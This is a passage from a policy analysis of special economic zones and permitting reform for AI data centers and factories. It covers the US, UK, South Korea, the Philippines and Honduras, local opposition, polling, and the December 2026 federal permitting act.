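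Other zones keep most of the rules and change who applies them. When the army closed Fort Devens in Massachusetts in the 1990s, the state created a commission to handle planning and permits there. The surrounding towns approved the plan for the site in advance, and the commission aims to decide applications within 75 days. It can still refuse a permit, but a company deals with one office and knows roughly when to expect an answer.

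A few zones have their own laws. The Dubai International Financial Centre has its own commercial law and English-language courts, although UAE criminal law still applies there. Dubai wanted to attract banks, so the zone mainly replaced rules on contracts and finance. Separate laws help a zone build faster only if they cover construction.

| Kind of zone | What changes | Examples | Legal delay it could remove |
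|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and customs | Taxes and duties | US foreign-trade zones | None |
| Administrative | Who gives approvals, and how fast | Devens, the UK's AI Growth Zones | Some of the time officials take |
| Own law | Which rules apply | Dubai's financial center, Próspera in Honduras | Depends on which rules it replaces |

Waiving red tape, as governments do in *AI 2027*, would require faster administration, separate law or both. Real plans often combine approaches. South Korea's proposed zones would offer tax incentives, speed up permits and relax hundreds of rules.

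### How zones have performed

Economists have more often studied whether zones attract investment and jobs than whether they speed up construction. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) estimated the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries from satellite measurements of their light at night. Growth was hard to sustain after the zones' early years, and moving into more advanced technology was also difficult. A related World Bank report found that zones had generally not grown faster than their national economies. Night light is a rough measure of growth, and would be especially poor for an automated factory that can run in the dark.

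Special economic zones worked better in China. Jin Wang (2013) compared cities that received a zone early with cities that received one later. The zones brought in new foreign investment without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. But the later zones brought smaller benefits and pulled more companies away from other places.

Some zones stay empty for years. India passed its main zone law in 2005, and in a 2014 audit its Comptroller and Auditor General found that only 152 of the 392 officially notified zones were operating.

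A zone may see a lot of construction without having caused it. Under the Opportunity Zone program, created in 2017, American governors chose poorer areas where investors would get tax breaks. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) used data on individual commercial building projects and found that governors favored areas where developers were already planning to build. Simply comparing these areas with others would therefore count buildings that were coming anyway as effects of the tax break. Brookings, a think tank, found that the money helped to create jobs and housing in some places, but in others it went to neighborhoods that were already growing or to projects with few local benefits.

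This research only partly applies to the zones in *AI 2027*. Many ordinary zones struggle to find tenants, whereas investors in the scenario put in trillions of dollars. But a government that created a zone on empty land would still have to supply it with power, water and roads, however much investors were willing to spend.

### American proposals

OpenAI proposed AI economic zones in November 2024. State and federal governments would create the zones jointly, with tax incentives for AI companies and faster permits for data centers and chip plants, according to PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development*. OpenAI also wanted a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines and fiber networks. Goetzel, in a post for the Harvard Kennedy School, calls the plan high-level and asks how governors and mayors could get more than a data center out of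 the data center boom.

Two later proposals are more specific:

| | Special Compute Zones | *Build AI in America* |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Institute for Progress, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 |
| Size | At least 5 gigawatts per cluster | 5-gigawatt data centers by 2028 |
| Land | Federal land, and old coal or nuclear sites | Mainly Defense and Energy department land in the West |
| Main legal change | Faster federal reviews, partly through emergency and defense powers | Federal environmental review in place of local zoning |
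| What companies give in return | Stronger security for their AI models | No equivalent bargain |

Under the Institute for Progress's proposal for special economic zones, the government would offer AI companies faster permits and help with finance in return for better security. AI companies are racing each other, so one that spends heavily to protect its models from Chinese state hackers may fall behind. With these benefits, protecting the models would make commercial sense.

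The Institute's cost figures help explain why a company might accept. A data center built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity cost about 5 percent of that annual amount. A finished data center that waited six months for power would lose about ten times what it spends on electricity in a year. Faster approval can therefore be worth far more than a tax break on electricity to an AI company that has already bought the chips.

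The president could take all five of the proposal's main actions without Congress: appoint a data center "czar", survey federal land, use the Defense Production Act, create categorical exclusions for federal financing and start new security programs. Executive Order 14318 later adopted two of these ideas, on federal land and categorical exclusions. But none of its four tests for a qualifying project requires a company to protect its models, so developers can get faster permits without doing so.

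Other parts of the plan are legally weaker. The Institute suggested keeping sensitive parts of environmental reviews secret, which would leave opponents with less to use in court. The Supreme Court limited such a lawsuit in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), but that case concerned the possible storage of nuclear weapons. Classifying the noise and exhaust of a commercial data center would be much harder, particularly because the Clean Air Act generally prevents companies from keeping emissions data confidential. The Institute also relied on an emergency provision in White House regulations that the administration rescinded in 2025, though some agencies have their own emergency procedures.

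*Build AI in America* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats local zoning as a worse obstacle than NEPA. Citing a survey of wind and solar developers, it describes zoning as one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Under its plan, the federal government would lease military and Energy Department land for data centers, close to other federal land that could supply power. Developers would then need a federal review instead of a local zoning decision, and the government has more power to speed up the federal review.

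Agencies would shorten that review by studying the general effects of AI data centers before anyone chose a site, then reusing the study for each project. This is more defensible than the shortcut at Townsite because the reused study would at least be about data centers. A local study would still have to cover the site's water, wildlife and noise.

Anthropic also proposed a way to avoid state approval for power lines, which probably face the longest legal delays. A line that crosses only federal land needs no state siting approval. Elsewhere, the Energy Department could partner in the line under a 2005 law and approve it in place of the state. The best-known attempt was the Plains & Eastern line from Oklahoma. The department agreed to take part in 2016, about six years after the developer's first proposal, and the partnership ended two years later with no line built. Anthropic had in mind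 much shorter lines of several dozen miles, which should be easier.

In July 2025, Anthropic expected a very large data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so a site would need its approvals in 2026 to be running in 2028. By November 2026, the Energy Department's four sites were still only potential sites, and Townsite had lost its approval.

### Objections, and a different model

The AI Now Institute defines special economic zones as areas where companies get generous tax breaks in return for investment. It claims that residents rarely benefit, citing material on Opportunity Zones from Good Jobs First, a subsidy watchdog. This objection is relevant to OpenAI's tax incentives, but less so to Anthropic's plan, which mainly changes who approves a project. AI Now also objects that communities can't hold the zones accountable. That applies more strongly to Anthropic's plan, which is partly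 intended to take the decision away from local officials.

Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy* proposes zones that the state would set up, with each community approving its own, along with a plan for land use and for benefits to residents and workers. Once the community had agreed, a public body would issue permits quickly, as one does at Devens. Data center companies might pay for power lines and water systems that factories could also use.

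If a community had to approve a zone before companies could build there, residents would argue about the zone once instead of fighting each project separately. A company would get a faster decision at an approved site, but it would have to wait for the community to agree, and the community might refuse. Residents would also have to judge the zone before they knew which companies were coming. If they approved an industrial park and a gigawatt data center arrived, many would probably feel they had never agreed to it.

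### What a state or federal zone could waive

Cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state, so a state legislature can usually take those powers back. It can give them to a special authority, whose board decides what a company may build. The state can also suspend its own taxes, along with any building and environmental rules that federal law doesn't require.

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, which the legislature created in 2007 to develop land connected with military bases, controls land use in its project areas. An early link to data centers came in 2013, when the legislature let the authority tax electricity used by the National Security Agency's facility at Camp Williams. The facility stands on military land, so it did not test the authority's zoning power. Utah also has an Inland Port Authority, which pays for improvements to industrial districts by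 borrowing against the higher property taxes it expects from them, according to Brookings.

A state cannot waive federal law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. This applies even to the air permits that states issue, because states issue them under plans that the EPA has approved and federal courts can enforce. If a state exempted a gas plant from a required permit, neighbors could sue the owner, as the NAACP sued xAI. The state could still speed up permitting by hiring more staff, holding hearings early and answering applications within weeks.

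No current law clearly lets the president set aside a county's zoning for a factory in a federal zone on private land. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress could pass a law overriding local zoning for factories or data centers. It already lets companies with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline take land along the route by eminent domain.

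The government could also buy the private land. The Institute for Progress pointed to a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets the Energy Department buy property or take it with compensation. But the purchase must serve the purposes of that act, which are mainly nuclear, and Congress must have funded it. The department might be able to justify buying land for a reactor, but a robot factory would be much harder to justify.

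The remaining option is for state and federal governments to cooperate. A willing state could suspend its own rules and override the county, while federal agencies sped up their permitting. This would not require a new act of Congress, but all federal statutes would still apply. OpenAI's proposal depends on this kind of partnership.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States in naming its zones. O'Malley's *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?* traces the term "AI growth zone" to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for the government. OECD's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) describes the zones as designated regions meant to speed up data centers and other AI infrastructure. By January 2026 the government had designated five: Culham in Oxfordshire, North East England, North Wales, South Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland.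 It reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* gives a mixed initial assessment of delivery.

The zones don't have their own law. Developers get help with planning and grid connections but still need planning permission, usually from the local council. Since January 2026, the government has also been able to approve nationally significant data centers itself. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) describes a "covenant", announced in October, that offers planning support and faster grid access to projects the government considers strategic.

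The North East zone probably saved no planning time at its main site. The government announced the zone in September 2025, but ten large data centers there had already received planning permission in March, and nobody was planning to build more. The £20 billion of investment in the announcement was an estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity supply, not money that companies had committed. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption obtained this information through a freedom of information request. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on the group's report, so this account is not independent, but it matches the pattern in American Opportunity Zones.

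In August 2026, the government announced a further £300 million of investment in the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, which it expects to support more than 3,400 jobs (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026).

A planned AI campus of about 500,000 square meters at Teesworks, a former steelworks on Teesside, has planning permission and forms part of the government's ambitions for the zones, according to BDC Magazine's *£10.3bn Data Centre Campus Unveiled as Teesside Targets Major Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). But the private network that supplies the estate has only about 200 megawatts of spare capacity, so faster planning permission could have helped only the first few buildings. A new substation should add another 1.44 gigawatts by the end of 2029, according to The Construction Index's *UK's largest substation planned in Teesside*. The area's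 mayor, Ben Houchen, called getting enough power to a site quickly the biggest problem for anyone building a data center in Britain.

Neighbors can still go to court, and WilmerHale warns that judges may cancel a planning permission. It cites recent cases in Buckinghamshire to show the risk of relying on a developer's voluntary promises instead of a full environmental assessment. A developer that skips the assessment to save time may later lose the permission, as Townsite did in Nevada.

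Residents have protested at some planned sites, but the UK government has no plans to slow data center construction. Keir Starmer, who introduced the zones, is no longer prime minister, but a minister in the current government calls data centers "essential infrastructure", according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

### South Korea's special law

Of the new plans, South Korea's would change the most rules. On October 20, 2026, the ruling party introduced a bill to support the three large projects that President Lee Jae Myung's government announced in June. The bill contains about 320 exemptions, the most ever in a single Korean law, according to Seoul Shinmun's *320개 규제특례 ‘초광역특구법’ 추진* (2026). The exemptions would shorten permitting and environmental reviews, allow larger buildings on a given plot, and ease visas for foreign specialists.

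A company or local government could also ask the national government to temporarily suspend a rule that isn't on the list. This is close to the broad waiver in *AI 2027*, although officials would decide on one rule at a time. A list of exemptions becomes outdated when technology changes quickly, and this procedure would let the zone adapt without a new law. Separately, the government wants to clarify safety standards so that humanoid robots that meet certain conditions can work without fences around them.

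The government expects to prepare a national chip park in less than five years instead of more than ten. Most of the gain would come from handling permits, payments to landowners and design at the same time. If these steps took three, three and four years, for example, they would take ten years in sequence but four in parallel, even if no official worked faster. Not all of the time saved is therefore legal delay, since design and land purchases would take time even if no permits were required.

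Local governments and companies would write the plan for each zone. Two national committees would review it, the prime minister would approve it, and the industry minister would then designate the zone. The government hopes to designate the first zones in the first half of 2027.

The labor rules have been the most disputed. One proposal would let research staff in the top 3 percent of earners agree with their companies to work beyond the 52-hour weekly limit. Others would extend fixed-term jobs from two years to four and make it easier for factories to use agency workers. The ruling party said it would submit a second version without the labor exemptions but set no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (2026). In October, 134 labor and civic groups demanded that the government withdraw the bill. The Korea JoongAng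 Daily editorial *Government must break megazone deadlock with labor* argued that the country could not wait while its competitors advanced. The law was still a proposal on November 9, according to The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026).

Construction has begun without the law. On November 28, Lee attended the groundbreaking for a 2.4-gigawatt AI campus that the conglomerate GS Group is building in the eastern city of Donghae. The campus is part of the projects announced in June, and its first 1.2 gigawatts should be running in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). The law might still help GS Group with later approvals or the second phase, but a company with a site and strong political support was able to start before any zone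 existed.

Oman's AI zone is more conventional. A royal decree established the zone in Muscat, and Oman's existing zone authority will choose a company to develop and run it. Tenants will get tax exemptions and simpler licensing, much as in other Gulf free zones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oman to Scale AI Ecosystem With New Special Economic Zone*. The government wants to attract firms that apply AI in fields such as logistics, healthcare and oil. Software firms need business licenses and offices more than preconstruction air permits, so the zone has little bearing on how fast a country could build factories.

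### The American zone on Luzon

In April 2026 the United States and the Philippines agreed to build a 4,000-acre industrial hub on the island of Luzon, as Interaksyon's *Philippines, US to build industrial hub for supply-chain security* (2026) reported. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led program to make supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. The terms first reported would let the United States run the site rent-free under American common law, with diplomatic immunity like an embassy's, on a two-year lease renewable for 99 years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *US To Create High-Tech Manufacturing Zone In Philippines*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said highly automated factories would run there around the clock.

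On those terms, Luzon would be the closest real counterpart to the zones in *AI 2027*. But American common law consists mostly of court decisions on subjects such as contracts, property and injuries. It has no equivalent of an air permit or building code, so the two governments would still have to agree on which environmental and construction rules applied.

Philippine officials have since described a more ordinary arrangement. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the agency that controls the land, said that "sovereignty will be retained by the host country", according to SunStar's *Pax Silica simply a manufacturing investment*. By December 1, Helberg was calling Philippine law "sacrosanct" and saying that the government in Manila would decide what gets built. He named no special rules for the zone and gave no date for settling the terms, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on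 Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026).

The schedule for the Philippine hub is also slower than the forecasts suggest for such zones. Bingcang had hoped to sign the main agreement in November and start preparing the site as early as 2027, according to Gulf News' *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list*. Construction is expected to start in 2028, about two years after the announcement, according to CNA's *Philippines eyes billions in investment from Pax Silica tech hub*. About 30 companies have expressed interest, but as of September none had confirmed that it would come. Companies will have to build their own power and water systems.

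About 1,000 Aeta, an Indigenous people, already live on the land and received a letter in July warning that the project could affect them. Their leader, Petronila Munoz, said officials had told them to leave by December and offered 30 pesos, about half a dollar, per square meter, which they all refused. Like many Indigenous groups in the country, the Aeta have no formal title, and Bingcang told the Senate that they live on government land. Gulf News' *'What will happen to us?'* reports that his agency declined to release the official boundary map. The local mayor has asked for public consultations, and several lawmakers want a formal investigation.

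The State Department expects environmental and community studies before any major development, so even this zone may keep some environmental review. A 99-year lease would have to last through many changes of government. The United States once had a large air base at nearby Clark, but in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have extended the American military presence.

### When a government revokes a zone

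Honduras is the clearest warning to investors. In 2013 it amended its constitution and passed a law allowing zones to write many of their own civil and commercial rules, collect their own taxes and use separate courts. One zone, Próspera, opened on the island of Roatán with American investors. Businesses there could follow the regulations of any one of several dozen countries or propose their own, but Honduran criminal law still applied. Residents of a neighboring village feared that the zone would eventually take their land.

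Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and became president in January 2022. That April, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. In December, the company behind Próspera brought an international arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion, roughly two-thirds of the Honduran government's annual budget, under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America. The company argued that Honduras had guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability.

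In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera continued to operate and said that international law still protected it. In February 2025 the arbitration tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the claim should be dismissed because the company had not gone to Honduran courts first. Revoking the zone did not close it immediately, but it left the company without a secure legal basis for new investment and Honduras with a potentially enormous bill.

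An American company in an American zone could not bring the same claim, because such agreements protect only foreign investors. But it could argue in US courts that the government had taken its property without compensation. A later Congress could still repeal a waiver for unbuilt factories, and a later president could stop issuing new waivers.

The risk of repeal matters less when factories pay for themselves quickly. Próspera's investors were planning decades ahead, while the robot in Forethought's example would earn back its cost in about five months. Investors who expected returns that fast might build even if they thought the next government would close the zone. They would have less reason to spend money on a port, a power line or a reactor that takes years to finish.

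## State and local opposition, and the limits of federal override

Honduras revoked its special economic zones after investors had built in one of them. American opponents usually act before construction, because county, city and state officials can refuse approvals that the president doesn't control. Local boards, governors and voters used this power against data centers across the country in 2025 and 2026. In December 2026 Trump signed the biggest change to federal permitting in decades, but its main provisions don't change local zoning.

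### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figure is $156 billion of data center projects blocked or delayed in 2025. It comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which adds up the publicly disclosed values of the projects on its list. The update also gives a total of $152 billion. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security firm, according to S&P Global.

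The tracker's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as "blocked" if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It counts a project as "delayed" if its timetable slips while the developer is still seeking approval. Of the $64 billion reported for the two years to March 2025, $46 billion was only delayed.

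Blocked projects can come back. In May 2024, the developer Tract withdrew the largest one in the first report, a $14 billion campus in Arizona. Three months later it announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the first stays on the list. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan and three months later proposed a smaller building on a part of the site that needed no rezoning.

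A few very large projects also dominate the totals. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* lists 20 projects worth $98 billion, more than 60 percent of the $156 billion total for the whole year. Data Center Watch warns against blaming opposition alone, since a project may also lack power, financing or customers. The annual total is therefore a poor estimate of lost investment. It could be too low as well as too high, since it omits projects with no disclosed value and those that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

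The growth in opposition is easier to trust than the dollar amounts. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted about $130 billion of blocked or delayed projects in three months, close to the total for all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes them all as "successfully blocked", although the count includes delayed projects. Fortune reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

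### Moratoriums, ballot measures and state bills

In April 2026 the board of Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a one-year moratorium, or temporary ban, on new data centers because residents were worried about electricity and water. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) reports that elsewhere in the state, Sangamon County approved a 600-megawatt data center the same month, by 17 votes to 10, and the city of DeKalb approved new facilities while its residents' water rates were rising. Champaign's ban may delay a developer by much less than a year if the developer can move to another county.

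Voters have gone further than many boards. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ slightly because they cover different measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, in which voters favored limits in 46 of 47 decided measures.

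Few of these measures ban data centers outright. The most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which would rule out any large AI campus. Some last only 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The results also come from places where opponents were organized enough to get a question on the ballot, so they overstate opposition in the average American town.

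Projects that already have approvals are often safe from new limits. Many states protect "vested rights", which let a developer finish a project under the rules in force when it obtained approval or started substantial work. National Law Review notes that approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits make them harder to replace. Companies therefore have a reason to collect approvals early, and those that already have them have less reason to fight the limits.

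State legislatures have been busy but more cautious. Mondaq reported that by May 2026, legislators had filed over 300 data center bills in more than 30 states. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 of those states, from both parties. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Bills about costs have done better. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts users of 20 megawatts or more in their own rate class and makes them sign long-term power contracts, so that households don't pay for their supply. An Illinois bill that would have required data centers to report their water use every quarter failed.

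### The Texas pause

The most important interruption came in Texas, which had courted the industry. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused all new data center connections to the Texas power grid during an energy audit. The state has more than 400 data centers. Slade, Stockton and colleagues put the centers' share of the state's electricity at 8 percent in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, a post from the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union.

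A developer can't avoid a pause on grid connections by moving to the next county, as it could with a county moratorium, but it can keep building during the pause. The site can still open on time if it has its own power plant or if the pause ends before construction is finished. If a finished site is waiting only for the grid, each month of the pause delays its opening by a month.

The federal government would have trouble overriding opposition from Texas. Most of the state's grid has few connections to the rest of the country and lies outside the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's ordinary authority. The energy secretary could use emergency orders to connect sites, but only temporarily.

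Despite the pause, Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. She is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas in more than 30 years. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that the exemption will soon cost $3.3 billion.

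### What the polls show

In all of the most recent polls, a majority opposed data centers nearby, but the questions were about different things. The Pew and Ohio Northern University figures in the table come from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), the Heatmap figure from The New Republic, and the Gallup figure from Slade and colleagues.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
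|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | Data centers | 70% disapprove |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | Data center development in their community | 75% oppose |
| Ohio Northern, October 2026 | Construction in their community (Ohio adults) | 55% oppose |
| Ohio Northern, October 2026 | Legal restrictions and caps on megawatts | 57% support |
| Pew, 2026 | A new data center in their area | About 60% would not be comfortable |
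| Pew, 2026 | Politicians who support building near their homes | 58% dislike them |

Survey results on data centers depend on how the question is worded. Data Center Watch's first report cites a survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. An Ipsos survey in late 2025 found only about half of Americans opposed, so opposition has probably also grown since then.

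Both parties are divided over data centers, and the split between them is smaller than on most environmental questions. Data Center Watch reviewed politicians in districts with large proposed projects up to March 2025. Of those who publicly opposed the projects, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Republicans more often objected to tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats to environmental harm. Republicans may outnumber Democrats among these opponents only because most large projects are in Republican states. By November 2026, however, Democrats had gained more from the issue. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans.

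The effect of data centers on the vote is harder to measure. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but Keith Durkin, who directs the university institute behind the Ohio poll, cautioned against drawing a direct connection. Republicans did badly across the country that day for many reasons.

### The opponents' reasons

The most widespread complaint is about electricity bills. When a utility builds lines and power plants for a data center, it usually recovers the cost from its customers, so households pay part of it unless regulators assign it to the data center. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found in 2024 that data centers in the state were paying the full cost of their service. But it estimated that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. It is therefore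 reasonable to fear future increases, though data centers don't explain every recent one.

This also helps explain why opposition extends beyond neighbors. Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a consultancy's report described in Fortune (2026). Few Americans of any opinion live near one, so the figure doesn't show that neighbors mind less.

Water use varies widely between sites. Sultana and Ahmed cite an estimate that American data centers use 1.7 billion liters a day, less than 0.2 percent of the country's water withdrawals. But about 40 percent of data centers are in regions of high or extreme water stress, where one large user can matter. Their best example is a 14-building campus in Yorkville, Illinois. The developers first projected that it would use 500,000 gallons a day. They revised this to 310,000, then 350,000, and by July 2026, after a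 change in the cooling design, to 42,500. The city will fine the operator if it uses more than 71,400 gallons in a day. Both sides can cite this example, since better design removed most of the projected demand, but the first projection was about twelve times the latest one.

A data center's air pollution depends mostly on its source of power. JLARC found that backup generators contributed little to Northern Virginia's air pollution. But a campus that burns gas around the clock, as xAI's does, can be among the largest sources of pollution in its region. Data Center Watch expects projects with their own power plants to attract additional opposition for this reason. Developers that generate their own power therefore address complaints about electricity bills but worsen those about air pollution.

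The evidence on noise is mostly local. JLARC concluded that the constant low hum of some data centers disturbs people living nearby, though it isn't loud enough to damage their hearing. Distance and sound barriers can solve much of the problem, and a zoning board can require both.

Residents' best-supported complaint may be that nobody consulted them. Near Canton, Ohio, a neighbor learned of a project when the construction equipment arrived, and the Bureau of Land Management took no comments before it approved the Nevada data center whose approval Boulder City appealed. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) notes that developers often hear from the public only at hearings, after they have made major commitments. Faster approvals make this worse if they shorten the comment period, but an early hearing held during engineering work need not delay the project.

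### The supporters' case

Local tax revenue is the supporters' best argument. JLARC found that the data center industry provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities where it is established. Once running, the facilities also add no students to local schools and little traffic to the roads. But the benefit depends on which government gives up which tax. In Texas, for example, a county may collect property tax from a site while the state loses sales tax on its computers.

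The jobs argument for data centers is weaker after construction ends. A typical Virginia data center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 when it is running, according to JLARC. A site that keeps expanding could employ builders for many years. The zones in *AI 2027* are closer to this case, because construction there never really stops.

National security is the argument for building data centers quickly, but it isn't a reason to build one in any particular county, because the country would benefit even if the data center stood 500 miles away. Trump has instead appealed to local interest, warning that communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor". Communities do give up revenue when they refuse one, but many prosperous American towns have no data center.

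### What Congress changed in December 2026

Congress has tried several times to speed up federal permitting. Daniel Palken, who worked on earlier bills as a Senate aide, recounts the attempts in Heatmap's *Transcript* (2026). One deadlocked in the Senate at 47 to 47 in 2022. The next produced the 2023 limits on the length of NEPA reviews. A Senate committee approved a third by 15 votes to 4 in 2024, but it got no further.

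In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have narrowed NEPA reviews and restricted lawsuits over them. The Senate negotiated a broader bill. Democrats wanted easier approval of power lines and protection for wind and solar projects, whose permits the administration had been revoking. Two senators from each party announced a deal on September 30, 2026, and put off the vote until after the elections (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*).

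The result was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reported that most Democrats voted against it and that many wanted to wait for the new Congress, in which they will control both chambers.

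Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* describes the main changes:

- **Lawsuits.** Opponents have 150 days to bring a NEPA challenge, down from six years. Courts may not issue injunctions or cancel approvals in these cases.
- **Deadlines.** Agencies still have two years for an environmental impact statement and one for an assessment, so any gain depends on how strictly the limits apply.
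- **Power lines.** FERC gets more authority to approve high-voltage lines between states.
- **Pipelines.** States will find it harder to block them through the Clean Water Act.
- **Data centers.** Developers must pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades they need.

A separate provision on "project certainty" makes it harder for courts and later administrations to change a project after its final approval. Wind farm and gas pipeline developers both wanted this because presidents of both parties have revoked permits for projects already under construction. Critics told NPR that the provision would protect some approvals even if they were illegal, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Tribes also objected to changes in historic preservation reviews, which still involve them only after an agency has made its first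 findings.

The act would have made little difference to most of the disputes over data centers in 2025 and 2026:

| Who intervened | Would the act have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| County boards refusing to rezone land | No |
| A Virginia court canceling three rezonings | No, the case was under state law |
| The NAACP suing xAI over air permits | No, the NEPA limits don't cover Clean Air Act suits |
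| An Interior Department board suspending the Nevada approval | Unclear, because the limits concern courts |
| A federal judge halting a project over its NEPA study | Yes |

The act could do much more for the grid. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the bill, estimates that power lines that used to take a decade or more could take half as long. Because approvals can delay these lines for so long, this may be the act's largest contribution to a fast buildout. How much time it saves also depends on staffing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates that the number of federal permitting employees has fallen by 20 to 30 percent since the start of 2025.

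### Whether Congress could override local zoning

Congress has the constitutional power to go much further, because it can regulate activities that substantially affect trade between states, as a gigawatt data center clearly does. It has already limited local control in different ways for gas pipelines and cell towers.

For interstate gas pipelines, Congress replaced local decisions with the FERC certificate, and a county can't use zoning to stop a pipeline that has one. States kept some power through federal environmental laws. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a certificate let the developer of the PennEast pipeline take even land owned by New Jersey. But the company canceled the pipeline three months later because it still lacked state permits, including a water certification. The 2026 act weakens this kind of state veto for pipelines.

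The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left zoning for cell towers to local governments but restricted their decisions. They must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons supported by evidence. They can't ban wireless service altogether, or refuse a tower over radio emissions that meet federal standards. The Federal Communications Commission later defined a reasonable time as 150 days for most new towers. A similar law for data centers might give a county six months to decide, and prevent it from refusing a site over water or noise if the site met a national standard. Because the county would keep its vote, such a law would be much easier to pass than a pipeline-style override, but it would save less time.

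The argument for overriding a particular town is also weaker for data centers, because they can usually be built somewhere else. A wireless network has a gap if one town refuses a tower, and a pipeline has to cross every county on its route.

The Constitution limits how Congress can override local governments. In *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states to pass laws or make local officials carry out a federal program. Courts would probably strike down a law requiring county boards to approve data centers. Congress could instead give a company a federal right to build even if the county refuses, and have a federal agency issue the permit. That agency would need enough staff to check plans that county offices check now. Local governments would still control the water mains, sewers and local roads the site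 might need, and Congress would find it harder to make them supply these than to override a permit refusal.

Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to grants, for example by offering more highway funding to states that set a deadline for zoning decisions. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Congress can't threaten to withdraw so much existing funding that a state has no real choice but to comply.

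### When a wide waiver might pass

A waiver for factories would most likely pass during a security crisis. Congress approved the border waiver in 2005 as part of an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. No senator voted against the bill, but most were voting on the war money rather than the waiver. A factory waiver could similarly be attached to a defense bill that members would find too politically risky to oppose.

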